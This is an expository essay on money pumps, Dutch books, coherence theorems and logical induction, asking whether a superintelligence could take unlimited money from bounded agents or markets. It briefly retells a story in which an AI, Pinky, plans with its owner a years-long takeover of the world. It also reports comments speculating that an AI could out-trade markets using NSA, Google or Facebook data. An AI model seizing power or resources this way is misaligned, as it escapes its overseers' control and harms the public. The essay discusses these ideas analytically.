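# Money pumps against bounded agents, and whether superior intelligence could take unlimited money from markets

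## What is a money pump, and what does the claim about unlimited money say?

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent would accept as each is offered, but that together are certain to leave it with less than it began with. The term is used in decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, firm, program or anything else that makes choices) ought to choose. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps since the 1950s to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational, because nobody with sensible preferences would pay to end up where they started.

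Real agents make mistakes because they have limited time, memory and computing power, and a far more intelligent agent could find those mistakes and trade on them. Some writers have extended the money pump idea to claim that such an agent could take unlimited money from other agents, or from entire financial markets.

### Trading in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with C and $100. A trader offers it B in return for C and $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers B to C. The trader then offers A for B and another $1, and the agent accepts again. Finally, the trader offers C for A and a third dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The agent now holds C again but has only $97. The trader has A and B again and can repeat the cycle. After 33 cycles, the agent has $1 left.

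*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, the short online post that this example comes from, points out an unstated assumption that the agent prefers B to C by enough to pay a dollar to swap. If an agent had the same circular preferences but would never pay for a swap, it would keep swapping round the circle and the trader would earn nothing.

Circular preferences can seem reasonable to the person who has them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first version of the money-pump story, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955 and credited to Norman Dalkey. A university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and they prefer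 the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate is back at the original offer and the dean is $60 richer.

On Gustafsson's strict definition, a money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational agent with the suspect preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The size of the payment does not matter on this view, because losing a cent for nothing is as good a sign of irrationality as losing a fortune. Nor does it matter whether anyone will ever face such a situation. So a successful money-pump argument shows that such a loss is possible, but not how large or likely it is.

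### Betting into a certain loss

The same trick works on beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology, gives a very simple example. Put in terms of the weather, the agent believes that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.51 and that a dry day also has a probability of 0.51. It therefore considers 51 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, the agent pays $1.02 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses two cents whatever the weather.

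Note what the bookmaker needed to know, which was only the agent's prices. A forecast would have added nothing.

According to the longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, if an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Conversely, if the prices obey the rules, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss, given some restrictions on the kind and number of bets. Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955. Both results concern bets that somebody actually places and settles. An agent with bad probabilities can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker skilled enough to exploit it. It could even gain, since a bookmaker who took the losing side of every bet would guarantee the agent a profit.

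The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called probabilities "coherent" when no one could make a Dutch book against them. Writers on decision theory now often use the word more broadly, and here it means having preferences and probabilities that fit the pattern of maximising expected utility. To maximise expected utility is to give each outcome a value, weight it by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. A short list of axioms defines the pattern exactly, and circular preferences break them. A coherence argument starts from the premise that incoherent agents can lose for certain, and concludes that agents should be coherent, or that capable ones will become so. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that disputes this argument, counts an agent as exploited when it loses something it values and its loss is someone else's gain.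 This plain definition covers both money pumps and Dutch books.

### Agents that cannot think of everything

The rules of probability require certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has noticed. A bounded agent, which has limited time, memory or computing power, cannot work out every consequence of what it knows, so it cannot always tell whether its own prices are consistent.

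A commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an online introduction to the subject, shows how hard it can be to check whether a set of bets guarantees a profit. In the example, there are n statements of the form "p is true, q is false and r is true", and each has a ticket that costs $1 and pays $(n + 1) if the statement is true. Buying all the tickets costs $n. If the statements cover every possible case, at least one ticket must pay, so the buyer is certain to gain at least $1. If they miss a case, every ticket is worthless in that case. Nobody has found a method that can always tell quickly whether the statements cover every case. Checking the cases one by one soon becomes impractical, because a hundred basic propositions, each true or false, allow about 10^30 combinations.

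The seller of the tickets may be offering free money without being able to see it, but the buyer has to solve the same problem before collecting with any confidence. An inconsistency that nobody can find costs its owner nothing. A more powerful agent could find some of the inconsistencies that the weaker agent cannot, and the argument about superintelligence starts from this ability.

### Efficient relative to whom?

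In finance, this step usually relies on the idea of market efficiency. Economists call a price efficient when nobody can use the available information to predict which way, on average, it will move. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The average change is zero, so a trader who knows only these odds has no reason to buy or sell, though a trader who knows more might. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for many years on the dangers of advanced AI, therefore suggests that efficiency is always relative to an observer. In his account, the stock market is efficient relative to an amateur but perhaps not relative to the best hedge funds, and economists do not believe that it is efficient relative to a superintelligence.

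Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment and mathematics, extends the idea from markets to agents. Its article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you when it still makes errors but you cannot systematically predict their direction. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a human who expected its guess to be 10% too high would be making a mistake, because the superintelligence could have used the same reasoning to correct its guess.

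Relative efficiency is a modest thesis and, I think, hard to dispute as a definition. It allows for a superintelligence that beats the market but does not specify by how much. One contributor to an online argument about efficient markets went further, writing that a good enough superintelligence could have made far more than 20% trading a single large company's stock between 2010 and 2020, and probably could have done so even with information a year out of date. The contributor used 20% as a ceiling on what investors could reasonably have expected from such a stock, to argue that prices had not come close to reflecting everything one could infer. The contributor treated the claim as common knowledge and gave no calculation. Even if it is true, it concerns a rate of return and not a sum of money. At 20% a year, a dollar becomes about $6.19 in ten years, but the claim does not establish how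 many dollars could have earned that rate at once.

People argued about that gap in 2021 in the comments on a short story by John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents and markets. In the story, an AI named Pinky explains to its owner, Brian, why taking over the world will need at least 15 years. When Brian asks about the stock market, Pinky replies that it will play a part, but that the market is not so inefficient and they have little money to start with. Pinky plans to earn its capital by doing cognitive work more cheaply than people do, replacing call centres, advertising, most of the media and the whole software industry, and expects this to bring in a few trillion dollars after some years. Wentworth said in his introduction that he did not believe the story's premise, but wanted to explore a world in which thinking was not the main bottleneck.

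A reader objected that Pinky was too pessimistic about trading, and suggested that such a system could perhaps make 2% a day by anticipating what other participants would do. Compounded over a year of 252 trading days, that return multiplies a stake by about 147, so $1 million becomes $147 million after one year, $21.6 billion after two and $3.2 trillion after three. Wentworth answered that he could believe in such returns on a small account, but that they get much harder to earn as the account grows.

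Another reader argued that the supply of shares would limit the AI's profits. Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $10 and the AI has worked out that they will be worth $20 when the results of a trial come out. Only so many shares are on offer between $10 and $20, and buying them pushes the price up, so the AI's own trades close the gap it profits from. Someone replied that the AI could keep finding other underpriced stocks, adding hardware as needed, until the whole market priced things as well as it did. Someone else expected the AI to run out of trading partners before then, as people became afraid to trade at all. Nobody in the thread had data, and they disagreed mostly about when the AI would stop making money.

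### Pumps and predictions

None of these market examples is a money pump. In each, the AI makes money by knowing or guessing better than the people it trades with, and those people may be perfectly consistent.

If the drug company's shares will be worth $20 should the trial succeed and nothing should it fail, a shareholder who thinks the chances are even might sell at $10. A buyer with better grounds puts the chance of success at 90%, which makes each share worth $18 on average. The buyer therefore expects a profit of $8 per share, with one chance in ten of losing the whole $10. The seller's probabilities add up to one, so by the converse theorem no bookmaker could construct a Dutch book from them. The seller's problem is ignorance, which is why Gustafsson excludes cases like this from money-pump arguments. If the exploiter relies on knowledge of what will happen that the victim could not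 have had, the victim's loss need not show any irrationality.

The two ways of losing also differ in how easily they can be repeated. A pump returns the victim to where it began, with the same preferences, so the trader can repeat it for as long as the victim has money and keeps accepting the trades. Trading on better information tends to remove the opportunity to profit from it. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a later online work that Yudkowsky co-wrote, states flatly that one piece of knowledge does not yield infinite money from the stock market, because trading on it corrects the price. Someone who pictures superhuman investing as a pump is likely to assume that it can also be repeated endlessly, without noticing that this needs a separate argument.

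People often confuse losing money through inconsistency with losing it through ignorance, which is understandable when the agents are bounded. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain difficult mathematical statement is true. A mathematician who has no idea whether it is true sells the ticket for 50 cents to a buyer who has a proof. Because the statement is provable, the seller was bound to lose in any possible world, so this is technically a Dutch book if the rules demand certainty about all logical truths. Yet the buyer won by knowing something the seller did not, and 50 cents may have been the most sensible price for anyone with the seller's time and talent. Whether to call the seller inconsistent or ignorant is partly a matter of taste, but it would be odd to blame the loss on the seller's preferences.

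### Four claims in one

The statement that a superior intelligence could take unlimited money from everyone else contains at least four claims, and someone could accept any one but reject the next.

1. **Every bounded agent has an exploitable weakness.** That every bounded agent makes mistakes is not quite enough. Another party must be able to predict the mistakes, and they must affect trades that the agent will actually accept.

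2. **The exploitation can go on indefinitely.** A victim may learn, walk away or run out of money. Duration and amount are also separate matters: a pump that took $1, then 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on for ever would never collect more than $2.

3. **A whole market can be exploited in this way.** A market is a crowd of agents, and what is true of one trader need not be true of the crowd. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker called J argues that groups of agents do not in general behave like a single agent, and that the most one can expect of many of them is a weak kind of efficiency, the absence of money pumps. Prices can also be wrong without offering anyone a profit. Yudkowsky's example is an overheated housing market, in which clever investors can see that houses cost too much but have no way to bet against a particular house.

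4. **Intelligence alone is enough.** *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* has an analogy that favours this claim: Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could give most opponents a rook and still win, so superior skill can make up for inferior resources. Pinky, on the other hand, was short of a bankroll. And when one of the optimists under Wentworth's story explained how an AI might get ahead of the market on a drug trial, the method was to use data from the NSA, Google or Facebook to find out who was in the trial and how they were doing, which is a matter of access as much as of intellect.

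## Do coherence arguments show that irrational agents can be exploited?

A coherence argument about advanced AI has two premises: an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited, and a sufficiently advanced agent will not be exploitable. The conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced agent will maximise expected utility. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to take everyone else's money needs only the first premise and the fact that people do not maximise expected utility. But that premise holds only under certain conditions, and a would-be exploiter cannot assume they are met.

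### Four axioms and the pumps aimed at them

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
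2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases.
4. **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B for sure, and some other gamble between them is worse.

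The theorem does not involve trades or losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the other results that writers on AI cite as "coherence theorems" and concluded that none of them supplies the first step. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem also connect axioms to expected utility without involving losses. Dutch book results do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and never does worse. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

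So only pumps can link breaking an axiom to losing money, and every pump needs assumptions about its victim. *Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009) distinguishes two kinds. A strong pump is a circle of trades like the dean's, which returns both parties to where they started, less the charges the victim has paid, and can begin again at once. A weak pump leaves the victim with what it would have had without trading, less the charges, but a lottery has been resolved, so the exploiter has to wait until the victim holds another. Armstrong proved that an agent with complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. If they are transitive, it is immune to weak pumps if and only if they also satisfy independence. This difference matters for claims about unlimited money because only failures of transitivity let the exploiter repeat a circle of trades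 at will.

An agent that cannot make fine distinctions is more likely to violate transitivity in a milder way than by having circular preferences. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The drinker cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. These two indifferences and one preference do not form a circle, but Gustafsson creates one by adding small charges. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost a cent and three cost two cents. The drinker prefers three lumps to one because the better taste is worth more than two cents. But the drinker also prefers two lumps to three, because they taste the same and two cost less, and prefers one lump to two for the same reason. A trader can therefore profit by offering these exchanges in a circle and charging an extra fraction of a cent for each.

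Gustafsson also gives an example of someone who violates independence. This person prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because they do not want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since they might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three risk of nothing added to both options, so independence requires someone who prefers the $1 million option in the first pair to prefer it in the second.

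Armstrong's recipe for a weak pump works on this person. Suppose they hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Before the draw, the exploiter offers a contract to swap the million, if the ticket wins, for an even chance of $3 million. The contract turns the ticket into a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which the person prefers, so they pay a penny for it. If the ticket wins, they prefer the certain million to an even chance of $3 million, so they pay a second penny to cancel the contract. They end up with what the original ticket would have brought them, less one penny if it loses and two if it wins.

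Nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes the nearest thing to one. An agent that refuses to run any risk of some terrible outcome will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, a 1% risk, or any smaller risk. The agent gets a lower risk in return, so even if the trade looks foolish, the loss is never certain.

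### Victims who can see ahead

The pump in the dean's office works only if the candidate treats every offer as if it were the last. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in the 1980s that someone who foresees where the trades will lead can refuse them, and Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard version of the pump.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. It knows that a trader will offer C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B and a small fee. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers A to B even after paying the fee. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A less the fee, and it prefers C to that. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and keeps C, which it prefers to A, without having paid anything.

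An exploiter can use the same foresight against the agent. Wlodek Rabinowicz built a pump that does this, in which the trader repeats offers that the agent refuses, and philosophers have since looked for neater designs, as in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). In the one Gustafsson relies on, the trader begins by asking for a small fee to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B for A, and if the agent refuses that too, C for A. The agent again works backwards. It would accept C at the last step, so at the middle step it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first step it is therefore choosing between B and A less the fee, and it prefers the latter. So the agent pays to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing everything.

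By extending the series, Gustafsson gets the agent to hand over more than $1,000,000, provided that small changes in its money don't alter its circular preferences. In theory, then, there is no limit to how much money an agent can lose through one inconsistency. The condition is hard to meet in practice, because a candidate who would pay $20 to move from one academic post to another probably doesn't have the same preferences about posts when a million dollars is at stake. The trader must also be ready to hand over B if the agent refuses to pay, and the agent must believe that the later offers will come.

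Another way to avoid exploitation is to make a plan and stick to it, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute agent decides at the start to keep A and then turns down all three offers, even the last, when it would rather have C. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, based on a principle called Decision-Tree Separability. It holds that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on old plans or missed opportunities.

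*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of his book, rejects the principle outright because agents that obey it do badly in some situations. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is an excellent judge of character finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and will give them a lift only if the driver expects them to pay on arrival. A traveller who considers only the options still available has no reason to pay once they reach town, so the driver, who can tell this in advance, leaves them in the desert.

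Whether resolute agents are rational is important to Gustafsson's question, which is whether circular preferences are irrational, but it doesn't affect whether a trader can exploit them. An agent that never completes a circle of trades will keep its money whether or not its reasons are rational, and it can follow that rule even if its preferences are circular. To do so, it must sometimes refuse things it wants.

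### Preferences with gaps

Completeness matters more than the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. Few people could say how they rank every pair of things they might be offered. Gustafsson replies that the axiom requires only that the agent have some way of ranking a pair if the question comes up, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having stored it.

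Thornley is concerned with agents that lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills will not mind which they get. If one pot gains a dollar, they will take that one, which shows that they were indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates completeness.

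A simple money pump can exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album in exchange for both, and then offers only the egg in exchange for the album. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, and after both it has lost a dollar. But its preferences don't require it to make the second trade. Gustafsson admits that this makes the scheme implausible as a way to exploit the agent, since the agent may keep the album, and then the trader has only exchanged the album for the egg and a dollar.

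Thornley adds that the agent is safe if it follows a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the egg plus a dollar would then refuse the egg alone. He argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose it turns down X and later has to choose between Y and Z. If both were worse than X, it would have foreseen this and not turned down X, so at least one of them, say Z, is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires the agent to choose Z. That could go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y, but then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and it is not.

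Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which forces a cautious agent to pay. Put in terms of the egg, the trader makes up to four offers, each only if the agent refuses the one before:

1. Pay $1 and the trader goes away.
2. Pay $2 and the trader goes away.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg and $1 for the album.

At the fourth offer the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the third therefore risks getting the album at a cost of $1 when it could have had it for nothing, with no chance of getting anything it likes better, so a cautious agent would accept the third. At the second offer it chooses between the egg less $2 and the album, and again might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a loss of $2, with no chance of getting anything it prefers to the egg less $1, so a cautious agent would accept the first offer and pay the dollar.

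An agent that follows Thornley's policy can safely ignore the first offer. Once it has refused to pay $1, it will not pay $2, and once it has refused the album for nothing, it will not pay for it. Gustafsson would object that a rejected offer is a sunk cost and should not influence later choices, which is Decision-Tree Separability again. Even so, the policy prevents the trader from getting the agent's dollar.

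In the comments, one of Thornley's critics proposed to repair the argument by swapping incomparable goods in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle of trades, arguing that an agent with no preference between them would not object. Another reader replied that this is true of an agent that is indifferent between the goods, but that an agent that cannot compare them might well object, for instance by keeping whatever it already has.

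Another critic offered a small theorem to show that coherence theorems do exist. Suppose an agent puts a price on every possible switch from one state of the world to another, and nobody can make money by collecting those prices on a round trip. Then if the agent would pay to go from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three switches would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. It also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. The two eventually agreed about the mathematics, and disagreed mostly about whether anyone had been misled.

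In a third exchange, a reader imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. If the agent is offered A or C and takes C, a trader can charge it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It has then paid two pennies for something it could have had for free. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about the later offers would choose A at the start. But he conceded that he had become less sure we can assume such knowledge when predicting how advanced AI will behave, and that without it the pump seems to work.

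That assumption is even harder to defend when a weak agent faces a much stronger one, because the stronger agent decides what to offer next. Thornley's policy would still protect the weak agent, but it could now require the agent to refuse improvements. If the agent had turned down A, it could not buy B for a penny, because B minus a penny is worse than A. It would have to keep C even though it wanted B. The agent can be safe without outthinking the trader, but it needs a good memory and the discipline to pass up such improvements.

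### A circle or a journey

A customer who pays to go from one city to a second, then to a third, and then back to the first may like to travel rather than have circular preferences about where to live. *On Money-Pump Arguments* raises this objection, suggesting that the agent may value the path between cities and not the city where it ends up. Anyone who buys a return ticket also finishes where they started with less money, but we don't usually say the railway has exploited them.

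Gustafsson warns that if an agent can always say that it cares about "A when I could have had B" as something distinct from A, no sequence of choices would ever count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That may settle the matter for a theory of rationality, but a trader needs to know what a particular customer cares about, whether or not it is reasonable. Someone who drives the customer round the three cities all day has to supply a journey for every fare, so the fares are income from work rather than free money.

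The same flexibility weakens the conclusion about advanced AI. Bales points out that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility if we are free to choose the agent's probabilities and utilities. The claim that advanced agents will maximise expected utility therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies what sort of thing the agents value.

### Would a capable agent get rid of its inconsistencies?

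Bales mainly criticizes the second step of the argument, which assumes that advanced agents will not be exploitable. The case for this assumption is that developers, pushed by market competition, and eventually AI systems themselves will put enormous effort into making AI more capable, and that being exploitable makes an agent less capable. Bales accepts that this creates some pressure but doubts it is enough to remove every inconsistency.

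Companies face plenty of pressure to make sound decisions, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose that Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular even though each director's are consistent. Boards still vote, presumably because the danger of exploitation is small in practice or because voting has advantages that outweigh it. This sort of evidence is only suggestive, and Bales himself calls it "handwavey", but it counts against the idea that competition quickly eliminates agents that can be money-pumped.

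His more careful argument weighs advantages against disadvantages. Immunity to exploitation is useless if no exploiter ever appears. A real exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means. If the agent's preferences are circular only over some rare mineral, a trader who has none of it can't exploit them. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from exploiters who use methods other than money pumps. Fraudsters lie, employers use their bargaining power, states threaten force, and investors who understand the stock market better take money from those who understand it less.

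Making an agent consistent takes effort that could have gone into teaching it about finance, which might protect its money better. Checking everything for consistency also takes computing power. Bales adds a subtler drawback for an AI that is designing its own successor. If the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of those preferences. If the successor comes to prefer A to C, it will spend resources on getting A instead of C, which the designer, who prefers C, will regard as worse than wasting them.

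Bales makes a weaker prediction: the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, mainly in situations that they often meet and where someone might actually exploit them. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for predicting behaviour. But he thinks the full argument would still fail, because there is no money pump for continuity.

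### A market that turns down free peppers

Markets suggest that agents can avoid being pumped without maximising expected utility, and John Wentworth, whose story about Pinky came up earlier, has used them to argue this. He debated the point with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who later wrote up the exchange as a dialogue with his own examples.

Alice and Bob make up a small market in peppers and mushrooms. An outsider proposes a deal in which Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Alice refuses, because she gets nothing for her pepper. The outsider then proposes that Alice gain three peppers and Bob lose two mushrooms, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have had as many mushrooms as before, so the market as a whole missed out on two free peppers.

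The market has not been pumped, however, and cannot be in this way, because every trade needs the consent of everyone who would lose by it. Wentworth calls this immunity weak efficiency. A strongly efficient system also takes any certain gain on offer. An expected utility maximiser that valued the peppers and mushrooms would be efficient in both senses, but the market is only weakly efficient. In Thornley's terms it has a preferential gap, since it will neither accept the first deal nor treat it as a loss to be avoided at any fixed price. Wentworth expects many systems that control valuable resources to be weakly efficient, because competition selects against those that lose resources. He sees no comparable pressure towards strong efficiency.

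Soares conceded that a system can be immune to money pumps without having a utility function, and that he had sometimes conflated the two. But he denied that intelligent traders would pass up the peppers. Alice and Bob would accept both deals, and Alice would then give Bob one of her two extra peppers, leaving each one pepper ahead. They would need a shared idea of a fair division, because their utility functions alone do not determine one. A utility function has no natural unit, so there is no single correct way to add Alice's to Bob's.

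They also don't always need side payments. Suppose both know the market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50, even if the rules forbid payments between them.

Wentworth wrote that the argument was correct, at least for markets of relatively intelligent agents, and that this was a big change of mind for him. He also concluded that someone could probably make a lot of money in real markets by selling something like insurance contracts, which would commit traders to the side payments they currently fail to make. That money would come from gains that nobody collects at present, so the traders could end up richer too.

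Although he gave up part of his position, he remained unsure how far the argument applies to weaker agents. He also doubted that a mind that began as a market of weak parts would choose to become a single maximiser as it grew more intelligent. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding pumps. There could therefore be a large class of agents that break the axioms and miss opportunities but cannot be money-pumped.

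### Who would do the pumping?

An agent can harm itself even when no one is exploiting it. One commenter on Thornley's essay imagined a creature that would rather be near apples than bananas, bananas than carrots, and carrots than apples. In a room with all three, it might walk between them forever. Bales allows for such cases, but notes that they justify protecting only against sequences of choices that are likely to arise naturally. An agent has reason to remove all its weaknesses only if an adversary is looking for them.

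Such an adversary must be able to find an inconsistency that the agent has missed and arrange trades that the agent will not see through. Weaker agents have more potential adversaries, and the most capable agent has the fewest, perhaps none. The pressure to become coherent is therefore weakest for the most capable agents, although coherence arguments about superintelligence require it to be strongest for them. A superintelligence surrounded by much weaker traders could keep circular preferences indefinitely and lose only what it wasted by itself.

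## Can an agent with limited computing power be safe from a more powerful one?

An agent that notices circular preferences can change them. Inconsistent probabilities are harder to remove, because finding them all would take unlimited computing power. Whether a stronger agent can turn the remaining inconsistencies into unlimited money depends on how much more computing power it has and whether the weaker agent has to accept the trades.

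### Why no agent is fully coherent

If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Like any mathematical truth, this follows logically from every other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

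*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives this example. An agent that doesn't know every logical fact can lose to anyone who knows one more, like the mathematician who sold a ticket to a buyer with a proof. But no computer program, not even a superintelligent one, can know every logical fact, because no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof.

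An agent can overlook an inconsistency even in a short list of probabilities. Suppose it gives A a probability of 60%, B 60%, and "A and B" 10%. A bookmaker sells the agent two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1 if B is true. The agent then sells the bookmaker a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if both are true. The agent has now paid $1.10 overall. If both statements are true, it collects $2 and owes $1. If only one is true, it collects $1, and if neither is true, it collects nothing, so it always loses at least 10 cents.

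Computer scientists call the general problem of checking such a list probabilistic satisfiability. The task is to decide whether any consistent assignment of probabilities to the possible cases fits a given list of statements and their probabilities. This includes checking whether a set of statements can all be true together, since an agent that gives each of them a probability of 1 is coherent exactly when they can. Even this special case has no known quick method that always works, because it is the ticket buyer's problem from earlier in another form. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research problems, concludes that we cannot expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

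The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 to relax the laws of probability. One way to do this is to require B to be at least as probable as A only once the agent has proved that A implies B. This is more realistic, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify what probabilities the agent should use before it has a proof.

### A market in mathematical statements

"Logical Induction" proposes a standard that considers only traders below a certain level of computing power. An agent meets the standard, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader can win an unlimited amount from it while risking a limited amount.

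"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the agent lists its prices, and it must buy or sell shares at those prices with anyone who asks. A separate process publishes theorems a few at a time, like mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database. The agent tries to price sentences sensibly before their proofs appear.

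A trader is a program that takes the date and the prices so far, including that day's, and returns orders. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵⁰. Such a trader can therefore run for longer each day, but its running time cannot grow exponentially.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, then by day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that could still be worthless, as far as anyone has proved. On day 10 it has ten shares worth $1 each, for which it paid $5. It gains another 50 cents every day after that. The most it could have lost was $4.50, and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

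Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation in general by valuing the trader's shares in every "world" that fits the theorems published so far. A world labels sentences true or false in a way that respects words such as "and" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

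A trader can meet this definition without ever collecting any money. Suppose a theorem establishes that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither sentence has a proof. A trader who buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If it can keep doing this, it exploits the market, even though none of the shares ever pays out. The definition also counts a trader who spends $1 in total on ever cheaper shares in a sentence that nobody can prove or disprove. The trader's holdings grow without limit in a world where the sentence is true, though it loses the dollar in a world where the sentence is false. Exploitation in this sense is therefore broader than a money pump, which has to make the victim lose for certain, so safety from exploitation is harder for the market to achieve and more valuable.

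### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the standard. They start with a single trader, whose strategy specifies how many shares it would order at any given prices. Each day their algorithm takes that strategy and searches for prices at which the orders can gain almost nothing in any world. The most they can gain is 50 cents on the first day, and this limit halves each day after that, so the trader never makes more than $1 in total.

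Such prices exist only if the trader's orders change gradually as prices change. Suppose a sentence is equivalent to "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy it. Otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no price at which it could break even. The definition of a trader therefore rules out sudden switches, so there is always some price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

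The algorithm handles every efficient trader at once by combining them into one firm. Each day it admits the next trader from a list of them all. It gives each trader a budget it cannot overspend and scales down the trades of those further down the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. But the algorithm sets prices that keep the firm's total gain below $1, so no trader can.

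The limit on each trader's winnings can still be very high. The algorithm multiplies the kth trader's trades by 2^−(k+b) when that trader has a budget of b dollars. The rest of the firm can lose at most $2 in total, so this trader can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from the day it joins. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $10, that is about $3.2 billion. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but it shows that a market can be unexploitable in the technical sense and still lose a very large amount of money.

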